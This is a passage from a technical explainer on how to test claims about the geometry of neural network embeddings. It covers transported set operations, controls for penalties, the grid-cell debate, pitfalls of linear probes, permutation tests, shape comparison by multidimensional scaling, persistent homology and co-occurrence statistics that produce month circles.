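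Their networks, called structural transport nets, learn an invertible map φ from the embedding space to a second space of the same dimension, where the researchers choose the operations. To combine two embeddings, the network maps both into the second space, applies the chosen operation and maps the result back:

z₁ ∪ z₂ = φ⁻¹(max(φ(z₁), φ(z₂)))

Here max represents union by taking the larger of the two numbers in each coordinate, and min represents intersection by taking the smaller. Together they obey eight laws that hold for unions and intersections: two versions each of commutativity, associativity, distributivity and absorption. For example, one version of absorption is A ∪ (A ∩ B) = A, which corresponds to max(x, min(x, y)) = x for any numbers x and y. Since φ only carries the operations from one space to the other, the operations on the embeddings obey all eight laws too.

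The laws hold for every invertible φ, including an untrained one. This is the same transport of structure that turned four arbitrary points into a group, with φ in place of the labels, so we can't learn anything about the embeddings from the laws alone. The operation on embeddings could still fail to match the real union of shapes. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that obeying the same laws doesn't guarantee a match, so they had to measure it.

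Pfrommer and colleagues also found that complements can't be imposed in this way, so they left them out. The complement of a shape is everything outside it, so taking the complement twice returns the original shape, and no shape is its own complement. But in Euclidean space, any continuous operation that undoes itself leaves at least one point in place, as reflecting the number line about 3 does with 3. So no continuous operation on embeddings can obey all the laws of complements.

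They generated 10,000 random regions of a square and embedded each as a vector of 1,024 numbers. They kept the encoder and decoder fixed and trained only φ. Then they built random expressions from up to ten regions, such as A ∩ (B ∪ C), decoded the network's answer and compared it with the true region. The score was the area of the two regions' overlap divided by the area of their union.

Pfrommer and colleagues did this for 28 pairs of operations, drawn from a list of eight that included min, max, addition, subtraction and matrix multiplication. Some pairs obey none of the eight laws, and only min and max obey all of them. Accuracy generally rose with the number of laws obeyed, and min and max were the most accurate. Two further designs learned the operations directly, without φ. They did better than transported operations that obeyed a similar number of laws, but much worse than min and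 max. When the researchers rewrote an expression in an equivalent form, min and max gave exactly the same region, as the laws guarantee. The answers from the directly learned operations typically drifted moderately, but in the worst quarter of cases they changed sharply after only two rewrites.

Comparing the 28 versions gives better evidence than a single comparison with and without a penalty, because they share their data, architecture and training procedure. But the operations differ in more than their laws. One of them adds two vectors and doubles the result, so in an expression with ten regions it can multiply the first region's coordinates by 512. Min and max never produce a number outside the range of their inputs. They also match set operations: if we represent a region by 1 at each point inside it and 0 at each point outside, min gives the intersection of two regions and max gives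 their union. Some of the lead of min and max may come from numerical stability or from this match with sets. The upward trend among the other pairs is therefore better evidence that the laws themselves help.

### Invariants and anchors

A researcher can also impose invariance under a group when the task is known to have it. For example, the loss could penalise differences between the embeddings of a photograph in its four quarter-turn orientations. Alternatively, the network could average the four embeddings, which makes the result exactly invariant for any weights. Either way, the network has less to learn from examples. This works well for satellite images, where a forest is still a forest after rotation, but less well for handwritten digits, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

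Another reason to impose structure is to make later interventions easier. If a loss anchors the months to a circle in the first two coordinates of a layer, a researcher who wants to change April into May knows which coordinates to rotate and by how much. In an ordinary network, finding the right plane takes substantial research. Still, the network with the anchored circle might keep a second copy of the month in the layer's other coordinates and use that copy to answer questions instead.

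### Would any penalty have done as well?

When a network trained with an algebraic penalty outperforms one trained without it, the algebra is only one possible reason. Regularisers that encode no algebra, such as weight decay, often improve accuracy on new data because they discourage a network from fitting noise in the training set, and even an arbitrary penalty could have that effect.

The control is to train the network with an arbitrary relation of the same degree and weight. In Sairam and Kulkarni's equation, the right side is a product of four discriminants, counting disc(Q₃) twice. The control could use disc(Q₁)³ · disc(Q₂) instead, or a random combination of such products. It should have the same number of adjustable coefficients, and its penalty should affect the embeddings about as strongly. Using the same λ for both penalties does not ensure this, because one may typically be a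 hundred times larger than the other. It is safer to match the average size of their gradients, or to tune λ separately for each with the same amount of effort. If the arbitrary relation improves accuracy as much as the original one over repeated runs, the improvement did not come from the particular algebra.

Sairam and Kulkarni's equation is not Bhargava's, so in a sense they have already run the experiment with an arbitrary relation. They have not run it with the true relation, in which all three forms have equal discriminants. Both versions would first have to be rewritten to depend on the embeddings.

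The same control works for labeled structures. To test whether a calendar circle helps a network add months, one could train some networks with a penalty that pushes the month embeddings toward a circle in calendar order, and others with the same penalty but a scrambled order. Both penalties spread the months out evenly and keep them in a plane, but only the first makes "one month later" a rotation by 30°.

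### Grid cells and the choice of targets

A loss can impose structure without an explicit penalty for it, because the training targets are part of the loss. Neuroscientists have argued about one such case for several years. Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. One hypothesis is that grid cells arise from path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every time step, to do path integration, and reported that some units developed grid patterns. If the task alone produced the pattern, that would help explain why brains have it.

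In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. The networks they trained to path integrate almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid patterns. The patterns appeared only when the researchers had deliberately chosen and finely tuned the networks' targets to produce them. Schaeffer and colleagues added that the resulting units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

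The targets matter because these networks typically don't output their position as a pair of coordinates. They output the activity of simulated place cells, and the researcher chooses how each cell's response falls off with distance from its preferred location. Suppose it is a simple bell-shaped hill of width σ. If we break the hill down into waves of different lengths, the longest waves are the strongest. Now subtract a second hill that is twice as wide and has the same volume, which leaves a peak surrounded by a shallow trough. A wave that completes k/2π cycles per unit of distance now has strength

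exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This is zero for infinitely long waves and greatest at a wavelength of about 6.5σ. A network with limited capacity can reproduce such targets most efficiently with waves of about that length, and three of them at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice. The lattice spacing then depends on σ, which the researcher picked.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, whose models had been criticized, defended them in 2023 in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They reported that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grids if their firing rates can't be negative, and they offered a theory of pattern formation to explain when and why. They also found that the trained networks matched recordings from real neurons significantly better than models designed by hand. On this view, the extra conditions are part of the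 explanation of grid cells.

The critics were not persuaded. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated that grid patterns almost never appear unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. A workshop paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. According to the notes to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, the critics could not reproduce key findings of Sorscher's 2019 work for their 2022 paper. Sorscher's group released its code only after that paper had been reviewed, and the critics then rewrote the code in newer software for further tests.

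Much of the disagreement is about whether the conditions that produce grids are realistic features of a brain or were chosen because they produce grids. Experiments on networks can't settle that by themselves. Recordings from rats do show grid-cell activity on a torus, but they don't show what path integration produces in a network. The narrower claim, that learning to path integrate is enough to produce grids, looks wrong if most networks learn the task without developing grids.

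The critics' method also applies outside neuroscience. A researcher can keep the task the same, change the format of the targets and see whether the structure survives. For example, a network trained to output the sine and cosine of the month learns from targets that already form a circle. If a network that only has to choose among the twelve month names also arranges the months in a circle, the target format doesn't explain the structure.

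## How are claims about the shape of an embedding tested?

Points in thousands of dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers test claims about their shape by reducing them to something simpler. They can use a probe to fit a two-dimensional plot to the labels, make a plot without using the labels, or count the holes in the point cloud. Each method can convincingly suggest a circle or torus for the wrong reasons, so each needs its own baseline.

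### A linear probe can draw any picture

Take one activation for each month from a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Write the twelve vectors as the rows of a matrix E, and the positions where we would like the months to appear as the rows of a matrix Y with two columns. Fitting a linear probe means finding a matrix W that makes EW as close to Y as possible. If the twelve vectors are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the matrix EEᵀ has an inverse and we can choose

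W = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹Y

Suppose the rows of E are the embeddings of the twelve months and the rows of Y are their target positions. If the rows of E are linearly independent, the linear map W = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹Y gives EW = EEᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y, so it sends every month exactly to its target. Twelve vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, even if they are random. This works for any Y, whether it places the months on a circle in calendar order, on a circle in alphabetical order or on any other shape. A perfect circle in the data used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the embedding itself is circular.

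Fitting the probe in fewer dimensions makes it less able to match an arbitrary arrangement of points. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a recipe for small datasets that first reduces the activations to five dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the points vary most, and then fits the sine and cosine by least squares. Five dimensions are too few to fit every arrangement of twelve months, but the probe can still partly fit a random one. With one vector per month, it accounts for 5/11 (45%) of the variance in the target positions, averaged over all possible orderings of the months. For seven weekdays the average is 5/6 (83%), so a probe that accounts for 85% of the variance in a weekday circle does little better than it would with the weekdays shuffled.

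When examples far outnumber dimensions, a linear probe is no longer guaranteed to fit perfectly, but high accuracy can still be misleading. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a linear probe can recover the quantities behind the data from any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one. The paper proposes also checking whether those quantities predict the activations, whether the activations' variance is concentrated in a few directions, and whether the probe works on data unlike its training data. In six pretrained image models, these checks showed more structure than random features would give, but much less than would be expected if the probed quantities dominated the activations.

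A failed linear probe isn't decisive either. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden activations reached about 20%. The activations contained the answer in a form that the nonlinear output layer could decode but the linear probe usually could not.

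### Held-out sentences and held-out months

The usual safeguard is to fit a probe on some examples and test it on others, but this is a weak test if the two sets are too similar. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes such a case. The probes read a model's activations at thousands of positions in a long sequence, and the quantity they predicted changed slowly from one position to the next, so a random split put test positions between training positions with nearly the same answer. To avoid this problem, the researchers also fitted probes on one continuous stretch and tested them on the next, and fitted probes on one sequence and tested them on another.

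Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't show whether the months are arranged in a circle, even if the training and test sentences are cleanly separated. Suppose we collect 100 sentences for each month, and the activations for each month form a tight cluster. A probe fitted on 80 sentences per month will place the other 20 correctly on a circle in calendar order. A probe fitted to a circle in alphabetical order will do just as well, because it only has to map twelve clusters to twelve points. Success on the held-out sentences shows only that we can read the month from the activation.

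In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to expose this kind of memorisation. Each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the evidence is how much more accurate a probe is on the real task than on the control. For a claim that months lie on a circle, the control has to shuffle whole months, so that all the April sentences might take October's place. This keeps the clusters and destroys only their order. If each sentence got its own random month instead, any probe that detects the month at all would beat the control.

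Leaving out whole months is a harder test, because the probe has no examples from which to memorise their positions. We could fit it on the six odd-numbered months, from January to November, and see where February lands. Suppose that each month's vector is the sum of two parts: its position on a circle of radius r, in a plane that all the months share, and a private part of length s, at right angles to everything else. The probe given by the formula above places the six odd months perfectly. It sends each even month to its correct position multiplied by

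3r² / (3r² + s²)

The angle is exactly right, and the distance from the centre depends on how much of the vector belongs to the circle. If r = s, February lands at 60°, three-quarters of the way from the centre to the circle. If r = 0, there is no circle. The probe still places the six training months perfectly, but every held-out month lands at the centre.

Saurez and colleagues used this split of odd and even months. They trained a linear transformation on the odd months alone to bring each month's activation close to a reference vector for that month and far from the others. In their plots, the even months also cluster tightly around the right reference vectors, which they take as evidence that the transformation captures temporal structure instead of memorising the training months. But they give no accuracy figure for this test, and the plots show only that the months form separate clusters,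 not that the clusters lie on a circle or follow the calendar. If the even months were already in separate clusters, a transformation that changed little would keep them separate.

Numbers provide many more classes to leave out. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for the numbers 0 to 999 that treats each of its features as a sine wave along the number line, with a learned frequency, phase and amplitude. The waves continue through numbers absent from training, so the probe can recognise those numbers too. They tested this probe and an earlier sinusoidal one on held-out numbers in ordinary sentences, such as recipes and medical texts, using activations from six language models. Both probes were more than 80% accurate in all but two cases and more than 90% accurate in most, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

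How well a probe generalizes can depend on the setting it was fitted in, as well as on the classes. Probes that Štefánik and colleagues fitted to arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, while probes fitted to sentences worked on both. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe for the depth of nested brackets that had high test accuracy but failed on held-out tokens, because it relied on which bracket characters were present. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), probes for Fourier features fitted on addition prompts transferred reasonably well to prompts about months, while plain linear probes did not.

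A good probe should also fail on a network that lacks the structure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used a linear map to project number embeddings onto a circle, then predicted each number's final digit from the nearest of ten evenly spaced directions. On held-out numbers, the probe was 84% accurate for a network trained to add nine-digit numbers, but 11% accurate for one trained to add three-digit numbers, close to the 10% expected by chance. The probe's flexibility therefore can't explain the 84% accuracy.

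Passing all these tests would show that a structure is present, but not that the model uses it. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports a sine-and-cosine probe that recovers the day of the year from a layer's activations, although ablating the direction the probe reads does not change the model's answers.

### How much evidence is the right order?

A plot avoids the problem of fitting if its plane is chosen without using the labels. The order of the labels around a circle is then evidence of circular structure, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features with more than one dimension, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. It found circles of weekdays and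 months.

Seven names can be assigned to seven points on a circle in 7! = 5,040 ways. A circle has no fixed starting point or direction, so the seven rotations of an arrangement and their mirror images count as the same order. That leaves 5,040/14 = 360 distinct orders. If the names were unrelated to the positions, the probability that the weekdays would be in calendar order would be 1 in 360.

A permutation test compares the real labelling with scrambled ones, and its p-value is the share of all labellings, including the real one, that fit at least as well as the real one. The seven weekdays have only 360 distinct orders around a circle, counting rotations and reflections as the same order. A test based on order alone therefore can't give a p-value below 1/360, or about 0.003, even if the circle is perfect. Measuring the spacing as well doesn't lower this limit if the measure ignores rotations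 and reflections. Twelve months have 19,958,400 distinct orders, so they can provide much stronger evidence. Four seasons have only three, so the p-value can't be below 1/3.

The calculation assumes that the researcher looked at one plot. Someone who tries every pair among the first five principal components, in each of 32 layers, looks at 320 plots. If the plots were independent, which they aren't because neighbouring layers have similar activations, the chance that at least one would show scrambled weekdays in calendar order would be 59%. A researcher should therefore either choose the layer and plane in advance or put the scrambled labels through the same search.

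Finding the weekdays in the right order doesn't establish that they form a circle either. They would also be in order around the centre of a horseshoe with a wide gap between Sunday and Monday. We have to compare distances to tell the two shapes apart.

### Comparing circles, lines and clusters

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) developed a way to compare how well several shapes fit the same activations. They gave language models short stories about three people, such as one giving the birthdays of Alice, Bob and Charles, followed by the start of a sentence to complete with one of the names. The main comparison used the activation at the end of the prompt, labelled with the date given for the correct person.

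The first step is to write each hypothesis as a distance function, which gives the ideal distance between any two labels. Dates become numbers from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), and δ is the difference between two of these numbers. Four of the seven distance functions work as follows.

| Shape | Ideal distance | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
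| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 1 for different labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column distinguishes the horseshoe from the circle because the two ends of the year are as far apart as possible on a semicircle but coincide on a circle. The other three functions describe a line and a semicircle with logarithmic spacing, and a circle with distances counted in steps around it.

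The second step is to find a linear map W from the activations x to three dimensions that reproduces the ideal distances d as well as possible. The loss, added up over all pairs of examples i and j, is

(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

Minimising this loss directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues use an approximation. They first use classical multidimensional scaling to turn the table of ideal distances into ideal positions, then fit a map from the activations to those positions, using regression with a small penalty on large weights. The result is a linear probe whose targets come from a distance function, so it can overfit like any other probe. They used at most 500 activations for each model and task, far fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B's activations, so the fit to the training data is again almost no evidence.

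The third step therefore measures the error, called stress, on held-out examples. Stress is the sum of the squared differences between the projected and ideal distances, divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. A stress of 0 means a perfect match. The date circle in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B had a stress of 0.08, which means that a typical distance is off by a little under 30%.

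Tiblias and colleagues ran the comparison on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. These shapes had the lowest average stress:

| Quantity | Best shape | Models (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 7 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 |
| Season | Clusters | 8 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 8 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 8 |
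| How often an event recurs | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Date of a historical event | Semicircle | 6 |
| Warm or cold month | None consistent | – |

The method also extends to surfaces. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a cylinder or a flat map in all three models tested.

Tiblias and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, fitted each shape on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure five times. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the shapes' rankings differed by more than chance, and a Nemenyi test to check which pairs differed. For most tasks, the top-ranked shape was not clearly better than those ranked second to fourth. For durations, recurring events and times of day, it was not clearly better than those ranked second and third.

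They broke the ties with 500 rounds of bootstrapping. Each round fit the shapes to a random resample of the data and tested them on the examples left out. The best shape for each task was then significantly ahead, except for warm and cold months. But all 500 rounds reuse the same activations, so adding rounds makes ever smaller differences significant without adding any data. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a circle reproducibly fit dates better than a semicircle, but only slightly, with a stress of 0.104 compared with 0.117.

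Some of the comparisons had little power to distinguish between shapes. A linear map can send four tight clusters to any four points in space, just as it can send twelve vectors to any twelve points. For the four seasons in Llama-3.1-8B, clusters fit best, with a stress of 0.0016, but a straight line had a stress of only 0.0022. With two classes, warm and cold, six of the seven shapes got identical scores, and the circle failed only because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such cases. By contrast, clusters could hardly have fit best for the 365 dates, because three dimensions have room for only four points at equal distances from one another.

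The best-fitting shape can also still fit poorly. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted the best-fitting shape again. For dates in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, the stress of the circle rose from 0.05 to 0.43, so the circle fits the real dates far better than the shuffled ones. For times of day in the same model, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. All seven shapes fitted these activations poorly at the end of the prompt, though the circle fitted best. There was a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the words that state the time.

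Tiblias and colleagues note that the apparent compression in the logarithmic lines may come from their dataset. The durations and frequencies in their prompts were already spaced roughly logarithmically, running from days through weeks and months to years.

A clear shape does not guarantee a correct answer either. Of the eight models, the instruction-tuned Qwen had the best date circle but chose the correct name out of three only 36% of the time, which is close to guessing. Evidence that models use such shapes has to come from other experiments, such as those in which the researchers added noise to the fitted subspaces.

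This method can test only shapes that someone has thought of. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a probe that learns its targets together with the regression weights, so the shape is estimated from the data rather than assumed in advance. Modell used it to study how Llama 2-7B represents time and place. Learning the targets also makes it easier to overfit, so held-out data matter at least as much here.

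### Counting holes

Topology offers a way to test shape without choosing a two-dimensional projection or an exact distance function. It describes a shape by its Betti numbers, which count its separate pieces, independent loops, and enclosed cavities, in that order. A disc has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, and a circle has 1, 1, 0. A torus has 1, 2, 1 because it is a single piece with one loop around the tube, another around the ring, and a hollow space inside.

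A finite set of points has no loops, so persistent homology replaces each point with a ball and grows all the balls together. As the radius increases, the balls merge, and holes appear and fill in. Each hole gets a bar that runs from the radius where it appears to the radius where it fills in, and the set of bars is called a barcode. Long bars suggest features of the underlying shape, while short ones may be due to the chance positions of the points.

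For twelve months evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the balls are separate until their radius reaches 0.26, half the distance between neighbours. The twelve pieces then join into a single ring, which creates a loop. The loop disappears when the balls reach radius 1 and meet in the middle. With fewer points, the loop appears later and its bar is shorter. The loop appears at 0.43 for seven weekdays and at 0.71 for four seasons.

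Outliers can do more damage. If we add a single stray point at the centre of the twelve months, its ball helps to fill the hole and the loop disappears at 0.52, which cuts the length of the bar from 0.74 to 0.26.

Noise also makes the holes harder to detect. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) defined a measure of how closely a barcode resembles that of a torus. A figure in their *Correction* (2025) shows that the measure followed an S-shaped curve as they added more random noise to 1,200 points on simulated tori. So a torus can remain detectable under some noise, then disappear from the barcode over a fairly narrow range of noise levels.

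Even a clean barcode doesn't always identify the shape. A sphere with two loops of string attached has the same Betti numbers as a torus (1, 2, 1). *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* lists the conditions under which Betti numbers identify a closed surface. The surface must look two-dimensional up close at every point, have no edges or singular points, and be orientable, meaning it has two distinct sides. The strings violate the first condition. To conclude that embeddings form a torus, a researcher should therefore check these conditions as well as count the holes.

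### The torus in recorded grid cells

The best-known use of this test on real neurons is with grid cells. Cells in the same group, or module, have hexagonal lattices with the same spacing and orientation. If a rat moves by one lattice step, all the cells in a module should return to the same activity, so the module's possible states correspond to positions within one tile of the lattice. Gluing the opposite edges of that tile gives a torus.

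Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded thousands of neurons in three rats and identified six modules, each with 65 to 149 suitable grid cells. At any moment, the firing rates of a module's cells form a vector with one entry per cell. The researchers kept the 15,000 vectors with the most activity, reduced them to six dimensions with PCA, and selected 1,200 points from the densest regions of the cloud. These steps remove noise and outliers, and the researchers report that they needed to reduce the dimensions to demonstrate the torus firmly.

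While the rats foraged in an open box, the barcode of every module had four long bars: one for a single connected piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. To find out how long a bar could be by chance, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's record in time by its own random amount and repeated the entire analysis, including the selection of points. The shifts preserve each cell's firing pattern but destroy the coordination between cells. In all six modules, the four bars were longer than any from 1,000 such shuffles. The researchers call this criterion a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not yet well established.

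They also counted holes using arithmetic modulo 47, which rules out a Klein bottle, a closed surface that isn't orientable. A Klein bottle has the same Betti numbers as a torus modulo 2 (1, 2, 1), but modulo 47 its Betti numbers are 1, 1, 0.

The absence of long bars is weak evidence that a torus is absent. During slow-wave sleep, only four of the six modules had the barcode of a torus. In one of the other two, the barcode for all 111 grid cells showed no torus, but the barcode for a subgroup of 69 cells that fire in bursts did. The remaining module had only 72 cells, which may have been too few.

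Other spaces can have similar barcodes, so Gardner and colleagues also used the two loops to assign a pair of angles to each moment of activity, then looked at where on this inferred torus each cell fired. The vast majority of cells each fired around a single location. When a rat moved from the open box to a track shaped like a wagon wheel, each cell's location on the torus shifted by an average of 31.5°, compared with 135.8° when the researchers matched cells at random. As a rat moved smoothly through the box, the activity moved smoothly across the torus. These results depend on each cell's identity and the rat's position, which the barcode doesn't include.

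Later work has strengthened the finding. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still, using two recording methods. di Sarra and colleagues found that shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds hardly affects the torus, but they also argue that rhythmic brain activity is key to producing it. The torus may therefore depend on more than the hexagonal firing pattern of individual cells.

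### What topology leaves open

Betti numbers don't measure distance. A perfect circle, a thin ellipse, the outline of a square and a loop that bends through five dimensions all have Betti numbers 1, 1, 0. This is useful for testing whether a model preserves the topology of a concept, but the barcode can't support a claim that the months are evenly spaced or that they lie in a plane.

The calculation also doesn't use the labels, so twelve months placed around a circle in alphabetical order have the same barcode as twelve months in calendar order. A researcher who finds a loop still has to check the order of the months around it, and for a small set of labels the limits on permutation tests apply again.

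A loop with the labels in the right order does not guarantee an algebraic operation either. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle and July is moved 5° towards August, the barcode hardly changes and the months stay in calendar order, but no single matrix acting on the circle's plane can carry every month to the next.

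## Could the statistics of the data produce the shape by themselves?

A circle of months in calendar order can arise from text without any arithmetic. Writers mention December near January more often than near July, so an algorithm that records only which words occur near each other can arrange the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues worked out when this happens. Part of their mathematics also applies to votes, genes and brain recordings, where PCA often produces curves simply because neighbouring data points resemble each other.

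### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used word-embedding algorithms, give every word one fixed vector. The result is a lookup table, with no later layers that could work out an answer to a calendar question. Both algorithms learn only from how often pairs of words occur close together. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ is about PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between two words as

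Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 for unrelated words, and 0.5 for words that occur together 1.67 times as often as chance would predict.

To a good approximation, word2vec finds vectors whose dot products match these associations as closely as the number of dimensions allows. Each coordinate comes from one eigenvector of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that changes only by a constant factor, its eigenvalue, when M multiplies it. A word's coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector, once the eigenvector is scaled to length 1, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. A 300-dimensional embedding uses the eigenvectors with the 300 largest eigenvalues.

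### A cycle of four words

Suppose that the association between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year, with these values:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. If we multiply it by the list (1, 0, −1, 0), the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and the autumn row gives 0. The result is 0.8 times the list we started with, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The same arithmetic gives the other three:

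| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Pattern over the year |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | Constant |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | Cosine, one cycle |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | Sine, one cycle |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | Cosine, two cycles |

PCA begins by subtracting the average vector, which removes the constant pattern. The other three patterns give each season three coordinates:

- Winter: (0.63, 0, 0.22)
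- Spring: (0, 0.63, −0.22)
- Summer: (−0.63, 0, 0.22)
- Autumn: (0, −0.63, −0.22)

In the first two coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.63 in the right order. The third coordinate raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, so the loop bends like a saddle.

Every symmetric circulant matrix of this size has these four eigenvectors. Its entries affect only the eigenvalues, which determine which pattern stands out in a plot. The circle dominates because neighbouring seasons have a stronger association than opposite ones. If opposite seasons instead had an association of 0.5 and neighbours only 0.2, the two-cycle pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the circle only 0.5. The main direction in the plot would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

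These statistics also produce the operation. The matrix that rotates the first two coordinates by 90° and reverses the sign of the third maps each season to the next, and applying it four times returns each season to its starting point. So even a group representation in the embeddings can come from word counts.

### Months and years

Karkada and colleagues call the underlying assumption translation symmetry: the association between two words depends only on the distance between them, so moving both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. For n words evenly spaced round a cycle, with association C(g) at a gap of g steps, they proved that word m has the coordinates

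√(2λₖ/n) cos(2πkm/n),  √(2λₖ/n) sin(2πkm/n)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where λₖ is the sum of C(g) cos(2πkg/n) over all n gaps. (When n is even, the fastest wave has one coordinate instead of two, and its factor is √(λ/n).) The result assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce M. It extends to grids in two or more dimensions, and physicists know a close relative: Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, connects the principal components of physical systems with the same symmetry to Fourier waves.

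The association between months in text falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. If the decay is exponential, the formula gives the second sine-cosine pair a radius at least half that of the first. This explains why the months look like a circle in a two-dimensional plot and a saddle in a three-dimensional one.

Years don't wrap round, so their matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, for associations that fall off exponentially. The years are spaced evenly from x = −1 to x = 1, and the association between two years is exp(−|Δx|/σ), where Δx is the gap between them and σ sets how slowly the association fades. The coordinates are still sines and cosines, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 2, the first is proportional to sin(1.84x), which covers 0.58 of a cycle, and the second to cos(3.19x) minus its average, which covers just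 over one. These two coordinates form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. The remaining coordinates oscillate faster with smaller amplitudes, and they add the "ripples" that other researchers had noticed in the curves language models use to represent years.

Sines of increasing frequency can also add up to an approximately straight line, so a linear probe can read the year from such a curve. For a cycle, Karkada and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/r, where r is the number of components the probe uses. Word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted trend. Word counts alone should therefore be enough for a linear probe to recover dates.

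### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words. The measured association between two months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the months formed a circle. The researchers left May out when choosing the plane, because "may" is also a verb and its vector lies off the circle. The formula predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their overall scale. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the years around them break the symmetry.

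They then compared these shapes with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The activations for months and years formed similar curves. The comparison is mostly visual, and the activations also had features that the theory doesn't cover. May moved towards its place on the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month. Gemma tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations. For American states, the largest component mostly reflected whether the name had two tokens, and the researchers omitted it from their plots.

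Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same approach to categories such as organism, animal and bird. Words closer together in the WordNet dictionary's category tree tend to occur together more often. From this they derived that the leading components separate broad branches first and finer ones later, and they found this pattern in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma's output vectors for words. They conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

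### Why the circle survives without month pairs

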